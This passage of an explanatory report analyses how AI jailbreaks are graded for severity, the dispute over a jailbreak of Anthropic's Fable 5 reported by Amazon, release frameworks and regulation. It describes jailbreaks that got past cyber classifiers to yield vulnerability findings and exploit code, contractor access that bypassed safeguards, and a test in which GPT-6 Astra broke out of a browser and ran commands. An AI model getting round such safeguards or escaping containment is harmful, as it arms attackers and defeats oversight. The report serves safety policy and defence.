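On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* had earlier reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented working exploit code, which fits poorly with the June 30 statement. Anthropic may not consider the demonstration a working exploit, but the difference matters because its classifiers are supposed to block exploit development.

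Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only requests within the company's safety margin, which are probably harmless.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed after reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

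The government has said much less in public. According to Gold, it said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's guardrails that gave the model Mythos-level capabilities. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One official said the administration didn't regard other models as threats of this kind because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have come if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

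Amazon hasn't given its own account. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask Amazon about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon seems unlikely to have wanted to damage Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company, though it also sells its own models.

The disagreement may be partly because Anthropic tested whether weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while officials may have been more worried about what else the technique could obtain. If a request gets past the classifiers when the flaws are simple, a more skilled user might use the same request to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Running Haiku 4.5 on Amazon's examples can't rule that out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets.

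Anthropic still has the better case on the public evidence, because it named the models it tested and described what they did, while the government has given no example of anything worse. But Anthropic was judging its own product while losing sales of it, so an independent judgement would be very valuable.

The nearest thing to one comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which enforced the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That would be a striking verdict from this source, but it is reported by Anthropic. It also concerns the safeguards as a whole and doesn't settle how serious Amazon's technique was. Some commentators have since overstated what CAISI found. For example, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*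 says CAISI verified that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI verified this.

### Minor, narrow and universal

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of dangerous help. On the publisher's assistant, a minor jailbreak would reveal a suspect's alibi, a narrow harmful one would reveal the murderer in one novel, and a universal one would reveal the murderer in every novel.

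These grades are easy to explain, but they combine how dangerous the help is with how many tasks the technique works for. Anthropic rates most narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. That is a poor rule when the attacker needs only one answer, such as an exploit for software that runs on a billion phones.

In its analysis of June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed judging each jailbreak on four separate criteria: its universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people could obtain the technique, and what CNAS calls depth. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation, or long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition for cyberattacks, since a technique that fails after one answer can't be used to direct an intrusion that takes hundreds of steps.

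### Scoring a jailbreak on four criteria

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
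| Breadth | For how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, and a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

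Anthropic uses capability gain and ease of weaponisation to cover different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much the answers would help somebody who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at handling language models. A jailbreak that produces many answers, most of them wrong, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

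The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to stop the technique, or if the technique could be combined with another known jailbreak. The option to raise the level answers much of the objection to treating narrow jailbreaks as mild.

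Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that somebody is already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it sets no date for a complete fix. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. CNAS lists a wider range of responses to choose from as the risk rises: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off public access. If a jailbreak gave many more people the means to attack a certain kind of system, CNAS would also have the government help the owners strengthen those systems.

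Adding the scores has a drawback. Suppose that each criterion has a maximum of 4. A public technique that anyone can use, but which gives slightly better help than existing tools on a few tasks, might score

1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11

A secret technique that gives expert help with almost any attack, but takes some skill to use, might score

4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 11

The totals are equal, but a hostile government that obtained the secret technique could do far more damage with it. An assessor would have to notice this and use discretion to raise the level.

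### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it, the capability gain would have been large. Doing the same today gives zero gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, as SecurityBrief New Zealand points out, so the difference in gain comes from the other tools available.

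Uplift should be measured against the alternatives an attacker already has, but if those include other companies' models, the baseline depends on the least guarded capable model on the market. If one developer released a strong model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other developer's models would be rated less severe. Those ratings would be correct, because an attacker would gain less from each jailbreak, but a run of low ratings could mean either that safeguards had improved or that dangerous help had become easy to get.

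### The Amazon report as a worked example

The scores below are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published a rating like this. They show how Amazon's technique would score if Anthropic's account of it were right, and how it would score if officials were right that it gave access to Mythos-level abilities.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | If it reached Mythos-level abilities |
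|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models did the same | At or near the maximum |
| Breadth | Low, because it found several flaws but did one kind of task | Higher if it also worked on other tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because the request was an ordinary one | High |
| Discoverability | High, because Anthropic has described it in public | High |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

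The same technique could therefore be rated at either end of the scale, and nearly all of the difference comes from capability gain. A shared scale would have given the two sides a common question to argue about in June, which is an improvement on an order without technical details. To answer that question, somebody would still have had to run the technique on difficult targets and compare the results with those of other models, and the rating would only have been as trustworthy as whoever ran the tests.

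### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams, software companies and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades to discuss how serious flaws are. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents an earlier scoring system for jailbreaks that also took CVSS as its precedent.

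The comparison with software flaws is weakest for fixes. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removes it. A jailbreak exploits a boundary that a model or classifier has learned from examples. Anthropic's new classifier still occasionally misses Amazon's technique, and somebody might find a variation it doesn't recognise.

Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof supports the view that jailbreaks will never disappear, but it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find one, and developers are mostly trying to increase that time.

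Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to fix than software vulnerabilities in one respect. When a software company issues a patch, thousands of customers have to install it, and some take years. Anthropic can change a classifier on its own servers and protect every user at once. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

A jailbreak's harm also depends heavily on how capable the model is and what it can access. The same technique might unlock routine help from Haiku 4.5 and expert help from Fable 5, so a company that upgrades its model without changing the safeguards can make an old jailbreak more serious. Resilient Cyber says the same jailbreak could do much more damage on a model that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's four criteria don't include a model's access, so customers would have to assess it themselves. Resilient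 Cyber expects that most won't, because few did so with CVSS.

The history of CVSS also suggests how a jailbreak scale could go wrong. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, although the scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method based on more of the circumstances. Anthropic's scale is better in this respect because ease of weaponisation and discoverability are rough estimates of how likely an attack is, but it has no separate criterion for whether criminals are already using the jailbreak.

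### Who assigns the score, and who hears about the jailbreak

Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can grade jailbreaks of its own model. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process that would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test it on models from several companies, and judge its severity. The two agencies would also decide when it was safe to tell the public. Their tests would provide a comparison across models, which only Anthropic has published for Amazon's technique.

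Resilient Cyber would prefer a standards body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. OWASP has been developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, and Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. An outside body would at least not share the developers' temptation to play down severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want something like it for other catastrophic risks. In their experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. They want each developer to publish a grading guide detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

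The independent clearing house they propose would alert affected developers and the relevant parts of government, and would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Two existing arrangements do part of this, though neither obliges a developer to act. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have agreed to share information. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which already handles software flaws.

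Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record that a developer knew of a danger could help prove negligence. This is plausible, but their evidence is a general warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's brief support for a bill to limit liability. They don't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason.

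Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides, because Anthropic had a fix for one technique in under three weeks, but fixing it that quickly meant more false alarms.

Anthropic has met part of what CNAS asked for. On June 30, it promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response, and give them early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hopes this will prevent further delays like the one in June. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. For now, these are Anthropic's voluntary promises to the government, and they don't give other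 developers or the public a right to learn about a jailbreak.

### From Anthropic's draft to an industry standard

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum uses nearly the same four criteria as Anthropic, scores each from 0 to 3, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Both organizations compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time.

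The Forum gives capability gain more influence by treating it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should prevent a trivial but popular jailbreak from getting the same rating as a rare and dangerous one. A jailbreak gets the maximum score of 3 for capability gain if it lets the model attack about as well as it could without safeguards. It gets a 3 for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. This is a lower bar than FAR.AI and AISI set for universal jailbreaks, so a 3 for scope doesn't mean that a jailbreak is universal in their sense.

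The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. If another company had reported a jailbreak to the White House in November, officials and the developer would still have had no finished standard to apply.

Both frameworks cover only cybersecurity. Capability gain and discoverability could carry over to biology with little change, since an assessor can ask whether a textbook or a weaker model would give the same help. Ease of weaponisation would need more work. A jailbroken model can sometimes run a cyberattack by itself, but somebody still has to grow a pathogen in a laboratory, and how long that takes depends little on how easy the jailbreak is to use. Capability gain would also be harder to check, because assessors can't safely test the answers.

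Anthropic's criteria concern what the attacker gets and how easily, so they can be applied to images, audio and video without mentioning them. A photographed request would score the same as a typed one if it gave the attacker the same help for the same effort. The form of the input would still matter to the people fixing the jailbreak, who would have to check whether a classifier retrained on the typed version also detects the photograph.

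## When is a model judged robust enough to release?

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but didn't say what score would have been too low. Somebody still had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for a model with Astra's abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for making that judgement.

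### From a test result to a decision

Developers first compare a model's abilities with a capability threshold, the level at which their framework calls for stronger protection. They start with abilities because a model needs no safeguards against harm it can't cause. The publisher's reading assistant, for example, would need none against revealing the murderer's name if it couldn't work out who the murderer was. Staff then collect the evidence about the safeguards, and executives decide whether that evidence is good enough.

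A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra might have seen ExploitBench's known flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise led by experts, it broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

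On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", while a new round of red-teaming was still running. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, but outsiders can't tell what result would have made the delay longer.

Biological thresholds are harder to test. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had the model with its safeguards removed scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as high, and Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. That margin alone gives a range of about 2.0 to 3.0 times, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold.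 Anthropic gave Opus 4 its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out the need for them.

Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It saves these expensive trials for weaker models that may or may not need protection, and even for those it now relies partly on comparison with other models. On automated tests related to the threshold, Claude Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Sonnet 5 or better, but worse than Opus 5. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 the same safeguards as those two models without running trials with people. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, had only the basic protections.

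### What the three frameworks require

The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kinds of misuse | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation |
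| Standard for safeguards | Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | At least as strong as ASL-3, with classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | A safety case showing that the risk is acceptably low |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |

None of the three specifies a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of hours that a jailbreak must take, or a separate standard for images, audio and video. Anthropic's standard is the closest to measurable, since a tester could run the same attacks against its old and new classifiers. But the standard is low, because members of the public broke an early version of the classifiers within a week.

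An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways a model could help someone get a weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether needing 30 hours to find a jailbreak is a significant obstacle.

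Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, which could fall well short of its recommendation. It explains that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The worry about competition is reasonable, but it gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

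Anthropic also relaxed its threshold for new weapons shortly before a major release. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) dates the revision to May 26, two weeks before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and explains it as a better match for the threat. In August, Anthropic reported that its models didn't meet the new threshold but might give such attackers significant uplift, so they might well have met the old one.

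In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a threshold, especially when an event is pending. He also acknowledges that Anthropic took the danger seriously and imposed "draconian classifiers on everything biological". In this case, the company's judgement protected the public more than its threshold did.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, which thezvi finds odd. The part of the policy that links a model's abilities to required protections therefore did not cover the cyber safeguards that led the government to restrict Fable 5.

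### A safety case in numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer has red-teamers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. It then uses a model to estimate how much the added effort would discourage misuse and how much risk would remain. It keeps updating the effort estimate after release so that it can respond quickly if the safeguards become easier to beat.

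A much simpler version needs five inputs. The expected number of deaths per year is

N × e × m × u × D

Here N is the number of people who seriously try to use the model for an attack each year, e is the share of them who put in enough effort to find a working jailbreak, and m is the share of those whom the developer doesn't stop in time. The model's help raises the chance of a successful attack by u, and a successful attack kills D people.

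With illustrative values, this gives

20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20

That is equivalent to one attack every 500 years that kills 10,000 people. Without safeguards, e and m would both be 1 and the expected number would be 200, so the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The ranges are also illustrative.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected deaths per year |
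|---|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 20 | 5 to 80 | 5 to 80 |
| Share who find a jailbreak (e) | 20% | 10% to 40% | 10 to 40 |
| Share not stopped in time (m) | 50% | 25% to 100% | 10 to 40 |
| Added chance of success (u) | 0.1% | 0.001% to 1% | 0.2 to 200 |
| Deaths per successful attack (D) | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2 to 200 |

Red-teaming mainly helps developers estimate e, and tests of monitoring help them estimate m. They probably know least about u. Anthropic's trial measured the quality of plans on paper, and every participant's plan still had critical failures. A plan that scores 2.53 times higher but still fails adds nothing to u, while help with the one step that was stopping an attacker could add a lot. Anthropic says its test results are hard to translate into estimates of real danger because it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much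 hands-on experience matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

The number of people who try is also uncertain. Anthropic (2026) describes biological misuse it disrupted, but nobody can count the attempts it missed.

The formula is reliable only if its inputs are consistent with each other. If the developer measured m among ordinary rule-breakers, the value would probably be too low for people who can find jailbreaks, because they are likely to be better at avoiding detection too. If the developer stopped only 10% of the people who can find jailbreaks, instead of half, the expected number of deaths would rise from 20 to 36.

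Anthropic made a similar calculation for new weapons in its August report. According to thezvi, the company estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range thezvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups.

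The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. thezvi thinks even the top is too low, partly because Anthropic itself believes secret weapons programmes already exist.

### Testing Anthropic's argument of February 2026

In February, Anthropic argued that its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It applied this rating both to the risk its models add beyond that from other companies' models and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

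Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need help for weeks or months, and so would need a jailbreak that works on many questions and leaves the answers accurate. It knew of no public jailbreak that did this. Anthropic considered the other routes less likely, including finding or buying a secret jailbreak, misusing a trusted customer's access, stealing the model, and piecing help together from innocent-looking questions. It also argued that its less protected models couldn't help much.

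The opening assumption is plausible but untested. thezvi objects that an attacker might be stuck on only one problem, which a single conversation could solve. Anthropic accepts that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short exchanges were enough to help an attacker, though its classifiers are meant to block those too.

Public jailbreaks are easier to rule out than private ones, because Anthropic counts a jailbreak as public only if an ordinary internet search can find it. Anthropic pays firms to look for private jailbreaks in hidden forums, but it admits that finding none may mean only that the firms couldn't get in.

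Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find a jailbreak on their own, because extensive red-teaming had found only a few, and most of those seemed to make the model much less capable. Both reasons now look weaker. thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so the bounty programme probably missed many. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks only slightly reduced the performance of Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report.

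Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The method should help Anthropic fix weaknesses sooner, but a well-funded attacker could build similar tools.

Someone selling a jailbreak on the black market would have to give up Anthropic's bounty and find buyers who wouldn't report the technique, and the buyer would risk detection. Anthropic sensibly plans to watch for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays.

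The most serious failure came through a route that Anthropic hadn't considered, the human feedback platforms where contractors had unchecked access to Claude for 11 months. The February report lists eight routes, one of them redacted, but according to The Next Web, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic was regularly sending identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that all three blocked the same content, but this check evidently missed the contractors' platforms.

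In February, Anthropic wrote that if harmful questions got answered during an outage of its output classifiers, it would treat the outage as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It had allowed for public universal jailbreaks on at most one day in five, but the contractors had something similar to one every day.

Anthropic raised its rating for February to "low" and now thinks other unknown gaps of this kind are more likely. Better measurements of how long a jailbreak takes wouldn't have revealed this gap, because the contractors didn't need a jailbreak.

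The February report also contains little about non-text inputs. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a virology test that includes images, compared with 22.1% for human experts, so Anthropic knew that the model could interpret relevant pictures. But in arguing for the safeguards, Anthropic doesn't mention whether they work as well on pictures as on text.

The argument gives good reasons to think that a casual attacker would fail, but it doesn't justify a rating as precise as "very low", especially since Anthropic attaches no number to either rating.

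### What outsiders can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. A more detailed voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, and in most cases for independent outside evaluation.

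The Act requires developers to document which types of input their models accept, and the Commission can consider these when it decides which models pose systemic risk. But the Act doesn't require a separate jailbreak test for photographs or speech.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The law lets developers choose their own robustness tests. They must list the types of output a model supports, but they need not report how well its safeguards handle different inputs. Anthropic complies with such laws through a framework separate from its voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy.

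The effect of an audit law such as Illinois's on robustness depends on what the auditor has to examine. Anthropic already promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review doesn't cover whether the results were good. A company could pass such an audit without anyone trying to jailbreak its model.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those terms don't require developers to test for jailbreaks, in text or any other form.

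### Can developers judge their own models?

The obvious objection to this system is that the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, grades them and profits from the release. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A report on a model that had crossed only the weapons thresholds wouldn't need one.

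The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able since April to request a review, but it didn't request one for the August report. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February report, but that part covered automated research, not weapons.

Developers can reply, with some evidence, that publication and outside testing keep them honest. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap and corrected its own rating. thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, now values them because they reveal alarming facts the company could have withheld. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used their system cards to report successful attacks by the UK AI Security Institute.

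But these outsiders can't stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after fixing the universal jailbreaks the institute had found, even though the institute expected that further work would find more. The decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it alone. Outside testing makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its safeguards, but it does much less to prevent the release of a model with weak safeguards.

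Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to change this, and set out principles for it in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the principles would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and let regulators block releases. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security.

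A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress drew a less favourable response when it leaked. Calvin objected that it would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a release. Thezvi thought it wasn't clearly better than no bill. A regulator with the power to block releases would also have to decide what counts as failing a robustness test, and the companies' frameworks contain no numerical threshold it could start from.
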